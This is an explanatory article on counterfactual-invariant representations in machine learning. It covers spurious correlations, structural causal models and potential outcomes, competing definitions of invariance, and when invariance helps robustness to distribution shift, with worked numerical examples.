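# Counterfactual-invariant representations and robustness to distribution shift

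## What problem is a counterfactual-invariant representation meant to solve?

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, and modern classifiers learn to do this from examples. A classifier is counterfactually invariant if it gives the same output for an input and for every version of that input that would have arisen had some irrelevant factor been different. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) introduced this condition for classifiers, and S. Chandra Mouli and Bruno Ribeiro developed a closely related definition for the internal representations that classifiers compute. Both are meant to make classifiers robust, so that they stay accurate on data that differ from the data they learned from.

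### A classifier that relies on sentiment

The standard example comes from Veitch and colleagues. A shopping site wants to predict which product reviews its customers will find helpful. The input X is the text of a review, and the label Y records whether readers gave it many "helpful" votes. The trained classifier does well on reviews held out from training. But changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" also changes its prediction, even though a review can be just as useful when its writer hated the shoes.

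Sentiment is the *spurious variable* here, written Z, which means that it affects the input but should not affect the prediction. Whether a variable should affect the prediction is a human judgement, and it can be hard to make. For example, a very enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers do find more helpful, and an analyst has to decide whether the classifier may use that connection.

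*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives two conditions under which a classifier picks up a spurious cue from a factor Z, such as sentiment. Z must carry information about both the text and the label in the training data, and the link between Z and the label must not be guaranteed to hold elsewhere. Training rewards any cue that improves predictions, so the classifier learns to use parts of the text that reveal Z. Not every unstable cue is spurious in this sense. The word "boring" probably counts more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance, but in both cases it bears directly on how good the product is.

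A *predictor*, f, maps an input X to a predicted label. Usually, a *representation*, Γ, first maps the input to a vector (a list of numbers), and the last stage of the classifier then turns that vector into a label. If Γ gives the same vector for the cheerful and sour versions of a review, the classifier must give both the same label, which is why much of the literature places the invariance condition on Γ.

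### Accuracy at home and away

Relying on sentiment to predict helpfulness does no harm as long as the relationship between the two stays the same. Veitch and colleagues tested what happens when it changes, using Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, with star ratings as a stand-in for sentiment. They set the strength of the association by hand, so that 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones counted as helpful in the training data. A rule that labelled every negative review helpful and every positive one unhelpful would be right 70% of the time on this data, but only 20% of the time on a test set where 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones were helpful. The real classifiers were less crude than this rule, but the ones with no special training against using sentiment still did worse than chance on that test set.

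A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training distribution and the test distribution. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes a change in how frequent the labels are from a change in what inputs look like given the label. Spurious correlations involve the second kind of change. The input can be split into core features, whose distribution given the label stays the same, and spurious features, whose distribution given the label changes. For example, photographs of cows mostly show pasture, and *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes a commercial image classifier that recognised cows on alpine grass but failed to detect them on a beach.

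*Out-of-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on data from such a shifted distribution, and it can be far lower than accuracy on new data from the training distribution. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular collection of real and fake news articles on which classifiers routinely score around 99%. All the real articles came from one news agency, whose name appeared in 99.2% of them. After Verma removed the agency's name, the topic labels and the duplicate articles, a simple word-count classifier still reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.98, apparently from house style alone. On LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked claims, the classifiers were close to chance at ranking true statements against false ones. Some of that drop may reflect the change from full articles to short claims, but Verma also tested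 a smaller shift within the original collection by training on some topics and testing on others. The larger neural model, which had outperformed the word-count model on the training distribution, lost 12.9 points of average precision, while the word-count model lost 5.2.

Ordinary evaluation misses all this because the held-out examples contain the same accidental correlations as the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) also point out that many different predictors can reach the same held-out accuracy, and that the training procedure picks among them more or less arbitrarily. They found that models that differed only in their random seed could behave quite differently under other conditions. So a classifier may rely on a spurious variable even when a predictor that ignored it would have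 scored just as well.

What developers can do is run *stress tests*, evaluations on inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds:

- A stratified test compares performance across subgroups of an ordinary test set.
- A shifted test measures average performance on a deliberately different distribution.
- A contrastive test modifies individual inputs and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

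Swapping "Great" for "Bad" is a contrastive test, and the Amazon test sets make up a shifted one.

Contrastive tests matter because an association in the data does not prove that a model uses it. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral towards the other, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" (odds ratio 2.86). To test whether models trained on MNLI rely on such patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, used a language model to remove each suspect pattern from a sentence pair while preserving the relation between the sentences' meanings, then measured how much the classifier's probabilities changed. On the same data, they confirmed nine of ten patterns as shortcuts for BERT, a widely used language model, but only six for its relative RoBERTa.

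Much larger models have shown related problems. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the accompanying image. With the images removed, GPT-5 still answered 37.7% correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Shuffling the answer options reduced that to 32.0%, which suggests that the model relied partly on the order or familiar look of the options. Shuffling did not lower accuracy when the images were included, so the shortcut showed up mainly when the image was missing.

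### Interventions and potential outcomes

"The same review with a different sentiment" is easy to say and surprisingly hard to pin down. The tool for doing so is the *structural causal model*, a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything the model leaves out. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, use such a model for product reviews. In slightly generalised notation it reads

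X = g(Z, C, U_X)

Y = h(C, U_Y)

Here C is what the review says about the product, and U_X and U_Y are noise. Sentiment Z is spurious in this model because it appears in the equation for the text but not in the equation for helpfulness.

An *intervention*, usually written do(Z = z), sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Intervening differs from observing, which Kaddour and colleagues illustrate with an espresso machine. The pressure gauge is an excellent guide to the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the gauge and forcing the needle to zero doesn't change that pressure. Similarly, selecting the positive reviews on a site may yield an unusual number of book reviews, because book reviewers tend to be more positive, but setting the sentiment of every review to positive would leave the mix of products unchanged.

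The *potential outcome* X(z) applies this idea to a single case. It is the text that would have appeared if sentiment had been set to z and everything else, including the noise, had stayed the same. To work out X(z) for a review already written, one infers from the text what the unobserved causes probably were, sets Z to z, and recomputes the text with those same causes.

Mouli and colleagues imagine a group of reviewers that shows why the noise matters. Nine in ten are straightforward, with a positive tone for products they like and a negative tone for products they dislike. One in ten is sarcastic, with a positive tone for products they dislike and a neutral tone for products they like. Half of all reviewers like the product, and we can assume the same is true of the sarcastic ones. A review with good content and a positive tone could then come from a straightforward writer who likes the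 product (probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45) or a sarcastic writer who dislikes it (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05), so the odds are nine to one that the writer is straightforward. The text alone therefore doesn't determine how the review would change if the writer's sentiment were different. Setting sentiment to "dislike" turns the tone negative with probability 0.9 and leaves the text unchanged with probability 0.1, because a sarcastic writer already disliked the product. Setting it to "like" makes the tone neutral with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the text unchanged.

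Nobody can look up the counterfactual review either. If the reviewer liked the shoes, X(like) is the text on the site and X(dislike) does not exist. Asking the same person to write a second review in a worse mood would produce a new text written on a different occasion, with its own noise. Feder and colleagues, citing Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), call this the fundamental problem of causal inference: we observe at most one of the potential outcomes for each unit. In medicine, for example, we can't observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. The edited "Bad shoes!" is therefore a guess at a potential outcome, and such a guess may be good for a two-word review but poor for a page of complaints.

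### Where the misleading association comes from

If sentiment has no effect on helpfulness, something else must produce the correlation between them in the data. Two mechanisms explain the cases in Veitch and colleagues' paper.

*Confounding* occurs when two things share a common cause. Suppose people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothes, and book buyers are also more likely to click "helpful". Positive reviews will then get more helpful votes across the site, because product category affects both tone and votes. Making a given review more cheerful would not get it more votes.

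*Selection* creates a spurious association through the rule that decides which cases enter the sample. Suppose a classifier predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review, and the film's genre is the spurious variable. Replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, changes the predicted rating, which is a sign that the classifier relies on genre. The training data include only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies get that many, but only excellent horror films do. Suppose there are 100 films of each genre and 20 of each are excellent, so genre and quality are independent. If the 20 excellent horror films pass the threshold along with 90 romantic comedies, 18 of them excellent, then every horror film in the sample is excellent but only a fifth of the romantic comedies are. Without the threshold, the association disappears, so a classifier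 that learned to predict high ratings for horror films would overrate them in the full catalogue.

Two variables are *independent* if knowing the value of one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged, as with genre and quality in the full catalogue. They are *conditionally independent* given a third variable if they are independent within each group of cases that share a value of the third. For example, sentiment and helpful votes would be independent within each product category if category were their only link. The notation A ⊥ B | C means "A is independent of B given C".

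### Which came first, the text or the label

The review example and the film example also differ in the direction of prediction, which matters a good deal for training. Readers vote on a review after reading it, so the text is a cause of the helpfulness votes, and predicting the votes from the text runs in the *causal direction*, from cause to effect. A star rating expresses an opinion that the reviewer already held and that shaped the text, so predicting the rating from the text runs in the *anti-causal direction*, from effect to cause.

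In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) offer a rule of thumb that when one variable is produced in response to another, the earlier one is typically the cause. The causal direction can therefore depend on how the data were collected, even for the same task. For example, if writers state their intention before they write, the intention causes the text, but if strangers later read the text and label the intention they find in it, the text causes the label.

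People can also disagree about the right causal diagram for one dataset. Veitch and colleagues draw an arrow from the text of a review to its helpfulness, while Mouli and colleagues draw no such arrow and have the content C cause both the text and the helpfulness. Sentiment is spurious in both diagrams. We need outside knowledge to tell which diagram is correct, because the texts and helpfulness votes alone are not enough.

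### From unseen texts to unseen distributions

Requiring a classifier to make the same prediction for counterfactual versions of a review that differ only in sentiment can help it on future data. Confounding and selection determine which combinations of sentiment and helpfulness appear, and how often, but not how a reviewer's feelings are put into words. When a site starts to sell more books, or a company drops its 100-review threshold, the mix of combinations changes, while the process that turns a reaction into a text can stay the same. The new data then contain more of the combinations that were rare in training, such as cheerful but unhelpful reviews, and a classifier that relies on sentiment gets those wrong.

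Now suppose that the classifier gives the same output for a review and for the versions of it that other sentiments would have produced. Its output then depends only on aspects of the text that sentiment does not affect, so a change in what sentiment is associated with has much less effect on it. However, the crude sentiment rule was right 70% of the time in the Amazon data, and a classifier that ignores sentiment loses that help wherever the old association still holds. Ignoring sentiment also doesn't protect against every shift. For example, it doesn't help if customers at a new site want different things from a review, because the relation between content and helpfulness has itself changed.

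## What does the definition require of a representation?

A classifier ignores sentiment, in the sense that matters here, if it gives the same output for X(like) and X(dislike) for every reviewer. Veitch and colleagues write this condition for a predictor f as

f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) almost everywhere, for all z and z'

"Almost everywhere" means that the equation may fail only for cases whose total probability is zero. Both sides of the equation refer to the same reviewer, not to two similar ones.

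This form starts from the reviewer, but a classifier only ever sees a text. Mouli and colleagues therefore use a form that starts from the text, which they credit to Mouli and Ribeiro's *Asymmetry Learning for Counterfactually-invariant Classification in OOD Tasks* (2022). A representation Γ is counterfactual-invariant to Z if

Γ(x) = Γ(X(Z = z') | X = x) almost everywhere

for every input x that can occur and every z' in the *support* of Z, the set of values that Z can take. The right-hand side refers to the input that would have arisen with Z set to z', given that the input was in fact x.

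When Z has only a few possible values, the two forms are equivalent. Suppose a reviewer liked the shoes, so the text on the site is X(like). If f(X(like)) = f(X(dislike)), then the output for the text on the site equals the output for its unseen alternative, as the conditional form requires. Conversely, if the output for the actual text equals the output for each alternative, then the alternatives all share one output. It does matter whether the condition applies to Γ or to f, because the vector Γ produces can change without changing the label f assigns, in which case f is invariant and Γ is not.

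### From one input to its counterfactuals

The three steps for working out a counterfactual review also give the right-hand side of the conditional form. They are called abduction, action and prediction. Mouli and colleagues give a small model in which we can do this by hand:

X = Z + 2U

Z is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The noise U is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, independently of Z. Suppose we observe X = 1 and want to know what X would have been with Z set to 1.

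1. *Abduction* infers the noise from the observation. Two combinations produce X = 1. One is Z = 1 with U = 0, which has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The other is Z = −1 with U = 1, which has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. So, given X = 1, U is 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3.
2. *Action* sets Z to 1 in the model and leaves the updated probabilities for U alone.
3. *Prediction* recomputes X. It is 1 + 0 = 1 with probability 1/3, and 1 + 2 = 3 with probability 2/3.

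Setting Z to −1 instead gives −1 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3.

The answer is a distribution even though Z and U fully determine X. The uncertainty arises because the same input can come from several different cases, which would respond differently to the intervention.

The conditional form requires Γ(x) to equal Γ at every input that this distribution can produce. In the example, Γ(1) must equal both Γ(3) and Γ(−1). The sizes of the probabilities, 1/3 and 2/3, do not matter, and an alternative with a probability of one in a million would constrain Γ just as much.

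The condition is strict because it must hold for every reviewer, straightforward or sarcastic. A representation that gives positive and negative versions of a review the same vector, but neutral versions a different one, is invariant for all the straightforward reviewers. It still violates the definition, because when a sarcastic reviewer's opinion changes, the text can change from positive to neutral. For any given content, all three tones must therefore share a vector. Reviews with good and poor content can still get different vectors, which is all a helpfulness classifier needs in this model.

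### Inputs that must share an output

It helps to draw a link between two inputs whenever some single case could have produced either of them, depending on the value of Z. Γ must agree at the two ends of every link. If Γ agrees on a and b, and on b and c, then it also agrees on a and c, so it must be constant along any chain of links. The links therefore sort the inputs into classes, and Γ is counterfactual-invariant exactly when it is constant on each class. (For continuous inputs, exceptions with a total probability of zero are allowed.)

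How much information Γ can still provide depends on the size of the classes. Let X = C + Z, where Z is 0 or 1 and C is the quantity we want to predict. The table shows two versions of this model, which differ only in the values C can take.

| Possible values of C | C in this case | X if Z = 0 | X if Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 or 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

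If C is 0 or 2, the classes are {0, 1} and {2, 3}. Γ can map {0, 1} to 0 and {2, 3} to 2, which recovers C exactly while keeping Γ invariant.

If C is 0 or 1, the input 1 can arise from C = 0 with Z = 1 or from C = 1 with Z = 0, so it is linked to both 0 and 2. All three inputs therefore belong to one class, and Γ must be constant.

An invariant predictor has to treat 0 and 2 alike, even though no single case could have produced both and each reveals C with certainty. If C and Z are independent fair coins, a predictor that reads C off the inputs 0 and 2 and guesses when it sees 1 is right 75% of the time, while an invariant predictor is right 50% of the time. But 0 and 2 reveal C only because of the value that Z happened to take. With C = 0, changing Z from 0 to 1 changes the input from 0, which reveals C, to 1, which does not, and an invariant predictor has to treat both inputs alike.

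The model X = Z + 2U has the same problem. We saw that 1 is linked to −1 and 3, and the same calculation links −1 to −3. All four possible inputs therefore fall into one class, so Mouli and colleagues conclude that Γ must be constant. *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments* (Mouli and Ribeiro, 2021) gives a more familiar example, in which rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees produces a 9. A representation that is invariant to this rotation cannot tell the two digits apart.

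### The causal model decides which inputs are linked

To draw the links, we need to know X(0) and X(1) for the same case, not just how each is distributed across the population.

In the version of X = C + Z where C is 0 or 2, suppose that both values of C are equally likely and independent of Z. Then X is 0 or 2 with equal probability when Z is set to 0, and 1 or 3 with equal probability when Z is set to 1. A rival model is identical when Z = 0 but has X = 3 − C when Z = 1. It gives X the same distribution for each value of Z, so no one can distinguish the models using data on X and Z, even data from an experiment that sets Z at random. But the classes are {0, 1} and {2, 3} in the original model, and {0, 3} and {1, 2} in the rival. A representation that separates {0, 1} from {2, 3} is therefore invariant in the original model, while in the rival model its output changes whenever Z changes.

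A *coupling* is a rule for pairing the members of one distribution with the members of another. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) defines a counterfactual model as a collection of couplings, one for each change in the variable of interest. A coupling is deterministic if each input has exactly one partner, as in the example with C equal to 0 or 2. Otherwise it is random, as in the example with X = Z + 2U.

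We can't construct a counterfactual just by changing Z and leaving every other feature alone. De Lara and colleagues explain why with an example about height and weight. If we take a typical man's data and change only the entry for gender, we get a woman who is 190 cm tall and weighs 85 kg, which is a poor guess at what the same person would have been like as a woman. A structural causal model avoids this because it lets the change in gender affect the other features. But to use one, we have to specify the causal graph, the equations and the distribution of the noise, which are rarely known in practice.

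De Lara and Ganassali (2025), in *What is a good matching of probability measures?*, note that two continuous distributions always admit infinitely many deterministic couplings, so choosing one requires an assumption that data cannot test. They recount that the statistician Philip Dawid considered counterfactual reasoning unscientific for this reason. The objection applies to counterfactual invariance because its definition only constrains pairs matched by a coupling.

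Sometimes there is a natural way to choose the pairs. De Lara and Ganassali describe a PhD programme that compares applicants from two equivalent universities with different grading scales. If the differences in grades come from the universities and not from the students, it makes sense to pair a student at the top 5% mark of one university with a student at the same mark of the other. An admissions score invariant to the university must then be the same for both students. This works because grades have an order. With several features, there is more than one reasonable way to define "the same rank", and the paper compares three that agree for a single feature but generally differ for more. A product review has no obvious ranking, so the pairing has to come from assumptions about how people write.

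### The invariant part of the input

If we replace each input with the name of its class, the invariant functions are exactly the functions of that name. In the C + Z example with C equal to 0 or 2, the name of the class is the value of C. Veitch and colleagues prove a general version of this result in their Lemma 3.1. They write X⊥Z for the *invariant part* of the input, which Z does not affect, and show that a predictor is counterfactually invariant if and only if its output is a function of X⊥Z.

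The proof starts from the full list of a case's potential outcomes, such as X(like) and X(dislike). The actual sentiment determines which text on the list appears on the site but does not change the list. If f is invariant, it gives the same output for every text on the list, so we can work out the output from the list without knowing the sentiment. We can also work it out from the text on the site, which is f's input. The output therefore uses only information that the list and the text on the site share, and X⊥Z is defined as all of that shared information.

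Conversely, an output that depends only on the list cannot change when sentiment does. This step implicitly assumes that the list does not reveal the actual sentiment. It could reveal it if some hidden trait of the reviewer determined the sentiment and also affected every version of the text.

The lemma guarantees that X⊥Z exists when Z is discrete, meaning its possible values can be listed. Veitch and colleagues add that a weaker technical condition also suffices. Some condition is needed because each equation f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) has to hold only "almost everywhere", so it may fail on a set of cases with probability zero. If the equations can be listed, all the exceptions together still have probability zero. With a continuous Z there are too many equations to list, and the exceptions together can cover every case.

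The two forms of the definition agree when Z has a few values, but they differ in the following contrived example. Let U be a random number between 0 and 1, let Z copy U, and let X be 1 if Z equals U exactly and 0 otherwise. If we set Z to any fixed number, it almost never equals U, so X(z) is 0 with probability one. Every function f then satisfies f(X(z)) = f(X(z')). But the observed X is always 1, because Z copies U. The conditional form compares this 1 with the counterfactual 0 and rejects any Γ that gives them different values.

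The invariant part of a review need not be a set of words that we could underline. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) give an example in which X = 2Z + N, where Z and the noise N are each 0 or 1. X is a single number that Z affects, so we cannot isolate the invariant part by deleting a piece of X. But changing Z changes X by 2, which keeps X within {0, 2} or within {1, 3}, so whether X is odd or even is invariant. Fawkes and Evans prove that in almost all discrete causal models, the only invariant functions of an affected variable are constants. The more basic route to invariance, which they credit to Kusner and colleagues, is to use only variables that Z does not affect.

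### The same distribution with different individuals

Agreement in every single case is a lot to require. Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, use a weaker condition. They choose a set of observed variables W and consider all the cases that share the values W = w. Writing Ŷ for the prediction f(X), they require that

P(Ŷ(z) = y | W = w) = P(Ŷ(z') = y | W = w)

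for all z and z'. Within each such group, the predictions must have the same distribution whatever value we set Z to, but individual predictions may change.

The choice of W determines how fine the comparison is. If W is empty, the condition compares entire populations. If W contains everything recorded about a person, it compares people with identical records, who may still differ in unrecorded ways. Quinzan and colleagues consider comparisons of single cases too fine-grained for their purposes. The weaker condition is also more practical because, under further assumptions, it follows from a statistical independence that one can estimate from data.

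Fawkes and Evans show how much the two kinds of invariance can differ. Let Z and U be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let Y = Z XOR U, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Setting Z to 0 gives Y(0) = U, and setting Z to 1 gives Y(1) = 1 − U. Both are fair coins, so Y has the same distribution in either case, even though Y(0) and Y(1) are never equal.

Suppose Y is a bank's decision on a loan and Z records which of two groups the applicant belongs to. Half the applicants in each group get a loan, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group. If we could move everyone into the same group, the approval rate would still be one half, so an audit of approval rates would not reveal the problem.

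The almost-sure version, which Veitch and colleagues use, always implies the distributional version, whatever W contains. Fawkes and Evans prove that the reverse holds only if W contains the outcome. Their distributional definition also fixes the actual value of Z. For an applicant from group 0 who got a loan, Z = 0 and Y = 1 together imply that U = 1. This applicant is certain to get a loan in group 0 and certain to be refused in group 1, so the distribution changes, which reveals the violation.

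Quinzan and colleagues' definition allows W to include Z but does not require it. Without Z in W, we consider everyone who got a loan together, and U is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Setting Z to either value then gives an approval rate of one half, so the violation goes undetected even though W contains the outcome. It therefore seems wise to include Z whenever individual decisions matter.

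This also explains a connection with fairness. In 2017 Kusner and colleagues proposed *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a person would have received the same decision if, for example, their gender or race had been different. Their criterion is formally an equality of distributions, as in the weaker kind of invariance, but here the two kinds coincide. This is because the criterion conditions on all the predictor's inputs, which determine the prediction, so W contains the outcome. Fawkes and Evans conclude that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to the definition of Veitch and colleagues, with the protected attribute in the role of Z. For example, a helpfulness classifier that is invariant to sentiment satisfies the same equation as a lending model that is counterfactually fair with respect to gender.

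### A disagreement over the name

Researchers disagree about whether "counterfactual invariance" means the same thing in every paper. Quinzan and colleagues cite Mouli and Ribeiro's use of the term for invariance to symmetry transformations as an example of a meaning unrelated to their own task. Mouli and colleagues, however, call their definition equivalent to that of Veitch and colleagues, provided that Z can take the same values in the test data as in the training data.

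Mouli and Ribeiro's 2021 paper shows where the two accounts differ. It assumes that every input starts out in a hidden standard form, such as an upright photograph. Some transformations of this form affect the label and others don't, and the observed X is the result of applying both kinds. A representation Γ is invariant in their sense if changing the irrelevant transformations, with everything else fixed, leaves its output the same. If Z is the choice of irrelevant transformation, this is the familiar requirement that Γ(X(z)) = Γ(X(z')). For example, when the only transformations are quarter-turns, Γ must give the same output for all four rotations of a picture.

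Even in this setting, counterfactual invariance requires more than invariance to a transformation of the observed input. Suppose the inputs are sequences of letters, and swapping the first two letters is irrelevant to the label while swapping the last two is relevant. Applying the irrelevant swap to the hidden sequence ABC gives BAC, and the relevant swap then gives BCA. Without the irrelevant swap, the result would have been ACB. An invariant representation must therefore treat BCA and ACB alike, although they differ by a swap of the first and third letters. A representation that ignored only the order of the first two observed letters would still distinguish them. Mouli and Ribeiro prove that the counterfactual requirement is stronger in general.

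The bigger difference is in the information the learner is given. In the work of Veitch and colleagues, Z is a named variable with a recorded value for each training example, such as the star rating of a review. Mouli and Ribeiro's learner is given a list of possible transformations but not which ones affect the label, and some may be absent from the training data. *Asymmetry Learning for Counterfactually-invariant Classification in OOD Tasks* therefore treats the problem as a search for the symmetries that a classifier must break to predict the label. A survey by Kaddour and colleagues describes this framework as similar to counterfactual invariance, which seems fair because the condition on the representation is the same, although the learning problems are different. Because that condition compares individual cases, it is closer to the definition of Veitch and colleagues than the distributional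 condition of Quinzan and colleagues is.

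## For which values of the spurious variable must the invariance hold?

The definition requires equal outputs "for all z and z'", so it matters which values "all" includes. Suppose a shopping site hid three-star reviews while a team collected its training data, but now shows them. The rating Z can be anything from one to five stars, and this full set of values is its *sample space*. The support of Z is one, two, four and five stars in the training data, and all five ratings in today's data. A classifier could give the same output for the one-, two-, four- and five-star versions of every review, and a different output for the three-star version.

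Veitch and colleagues require invariance over the whole sample space, so by their definition this classifier is not invariant. Mouli and colleagues require it only over the support of Z, so by their definition it is invariant on the training data. They avoid the conflict by assuming that Z has the same support in the training and test data.

Mouli and Ribeiro (2021) let the training and test supports of the spurious variable differ. They require Γ(X(z)) = Γ(X(z')) for every z in the training support and every z' in the test support. This amounts to invariance over every value in either support, because if the outputs for two training values both equal the output for some test value, they also equal each other, and the same argument works for two test values. Veitch and colleagues require the same thing, unless the sample space contains values that occur in neither support.

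### When a new value makes different cases look the same

We can extend the earlier model X = C + Z to show the possible effects of a larger test support. Z is 0 or 1 in training, and 0, 1 or 2 in the test data.

| Possible values of C | C in this case | X if Z = 0 | X if Z = 1 | X if Z = 2 (test only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 or 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
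| 0 or 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If C is 0 or 2, the earlier representation, which separates {0, 1} from {2, 3}, still works perfectly in training. But when Z = 2, a case with C = 0 produces the input 2, so the classifier wrongly predicts C = 2. If every test case has Z = 2 and half have C = 0, at least half of the predictions are wrong.

Requiring invariance over {0, 1, 2} from the start leaves only constant functions. The inputs 0, 1 and 2 must share an output because they all arise when C = 0, and the inputs 2, 3 and 4 must share an output because they all arise when C = 2. The input 2 belongs to both groups, so all five inputs must share an output. A *collision* like this occurs when the new value of Z produces an input that also arises from a case with a different C.

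More data cannot remove a collision, because a predictor given only X = 2 must give the same answer for both cases. If all six combinations of C and Z are equally likely, the best possible predictor is right five times out of six. The classifier trained on {0, 1} does just as well if it happens to assign the unfamiliar input 4 to C = 2, while a constant predictor is right only half the time. The constant doesn't offer a better guarantee either, because the trained classifier gets every C = 2 case right, so its accuracy can't fall below 50% as long as half of the cases have C = 2. Requiring invariance over the wider range would therefore gain nothing in this example.

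The farther apart the cases are, the wider the range can be. If C is 0 or some whole number c, and Z can be any whole number from 0 to m, the two groups of inputs stay separate exactly when c is greater than m. Similarly, a 6 and a 9 remain distinguishable if rotations go up to 45 degrees either way, but at 90 degrees, a 6 turned one way looks the same as a 9 turned the other way. A requirement of invariance to rotation should therefore state the range of angles.

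### When the training data leave the output open

If C is 0 or 3, there is no collision. The inputs fall into {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}, so a representation can be invariant over all three values of Z and still recover C. (Such clean separation is unusual, as the result of Fawkes and Evans on discrete models implies.) The difficulty now is finding that representation, because the inputs 2 and 5 never appear in training. Four predictors fit the training data perfectly and differ only on those two inputs:

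| Prediction for X = 2 | Prediction for X = 5 | Accuracy in training | Accuracy if Z = 2 and C is balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

This is called *underspecification*. The training data do not determine the output, so it depends on the learning algorithm. An algorithm that copies the nearest training example would get 5 right, because the nearest example is 4. But this rule would not determine the prediction for 2, which is equally close to 1 and 3.

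The answer follows if we know that X = C + Z. An input of 1 must come from C = 0 and Z = 1, so setting Z to 2 would give 2, which makes 1 and 2 counterfactual versions of the same input. But the training data fit another model equally well, in which Z = 2 turns C = 0 into 5 and C = 3 into 2. Under that model, the predictor in the last row is perfect and the one in the first row is always wrong.

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) treats this as a general problem with interventions that push inputs outside their training support. Two causal models can agree on all the observed data but contain functions that differ outside it. Generalising to such inputs therefore requires the right restriction on which functions are possible. For example, if we assume that the predicted C never decreases as X increases, the prediction for 5 must be 3, but the prediction for 2 is still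 open.

If there is a collision, no function of X can be both invariant and informative, so developers have to narrow the range of Z or measure something else about each case. If the output is underspecified, such a function exists, and developers can find it using either training examples with the new value or a correct assumption about how Z affects the input.

### Ignoring what never changed

Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the made-up colour "grue" is a philosophical example of underspecification. Grue means green until some future date and blue afterwards, so every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" just as well as "emeralds are green". *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a machine-learning version, in which a network learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The network could have learned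 the intended rule, or a rule that gives the intended answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. Both rules fit every training image, and a network can represent one nearly as easily as the other.

Their answer is to prefer *sparse* rules, which depend on few features of the input. They prove that if the true rule and the learned rule each use at most k of n features, then a rule that fits enough training examples will also do well on test data, provided that the features used by either rule have the same distribution in both places. All other features may change arbitrarily. The number of examples needed is roughly

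(d + k log n) / ε

where ε is the error we are willing to accept and d measures how flexible the rules are. Because n enters only through its logarithm, even a very large number of irrelevant features adds little to the cost. The condition has to include the features that the learned rule uses. Otherwise it would allow the rule that depends on the pixel, whose colour does change at test time.

This supports preferring invariance when Z has a feature of its own, like the pixel. A sparse rule that doesn't use the pixel gives the same output whatever the pixel's colour, including colours that never occurred in training. Sentiment is harder because it affects words throughout a review. Aaronson and colleagues extend their result to rules that depend on a few weighted combinations of features, which helps if sentiment and content affect different combinations. The extension doesn't help with X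 = C + Z, because the input is a single number that every useful predictor must use, and its test values lie outside the training data.

A rare value is a much smaller problem than an absent one. Suppose Z = 2 makes up 1% of the training data and all of the test data, with C balanced in both. The inputs 2 and 5 are then 100 times as common in testing as in training, and the theoretical bound requires a little more than 100 times as many examples as it would with no shift. That much data may be hard to collect, but if Z = 2 never occurs in training, the bound gives no guarantee for any number of examples.

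The large experiments in *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) support this. They tested 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets and measured accuracy on each model's worst subgroup. On datasets dominated by spurious correlations, rebalancing the examples used to train the last stage of the classifier raised this accuracy by an average of 8.1 points over ordinary training. On datasets whose test images came from subgroups missing from the training data, it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, as expected, because rebalancing gives more weight to rare groups but cannot give weight to a group with no examples. Some methods did a little better than ordinary training on individual datasets. On Living17, an image dataset with unseen subtypes of each class, the best method reached 33.1% on the worst subgroup, compared with 27.7% for ordinary training.

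### Training data with a single value

In the extreme case, Z never varies in training. Mouli and Ribeiro call such data *economical*. For example, most photographs in image collections are upright because the people who assemble them look for varied subjects and have no reason to vary the orientation. Mouli and Ribeiro therefore treat the missing variation as evidence that orientation does not affect the label.

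That inference is only as reliable as its assumptions about the people who collected the data. It works well for upright photographs. But if a site hid three-star reviews because of a software setting, the inference would be a poor reason to think those reviews are no different from the others.

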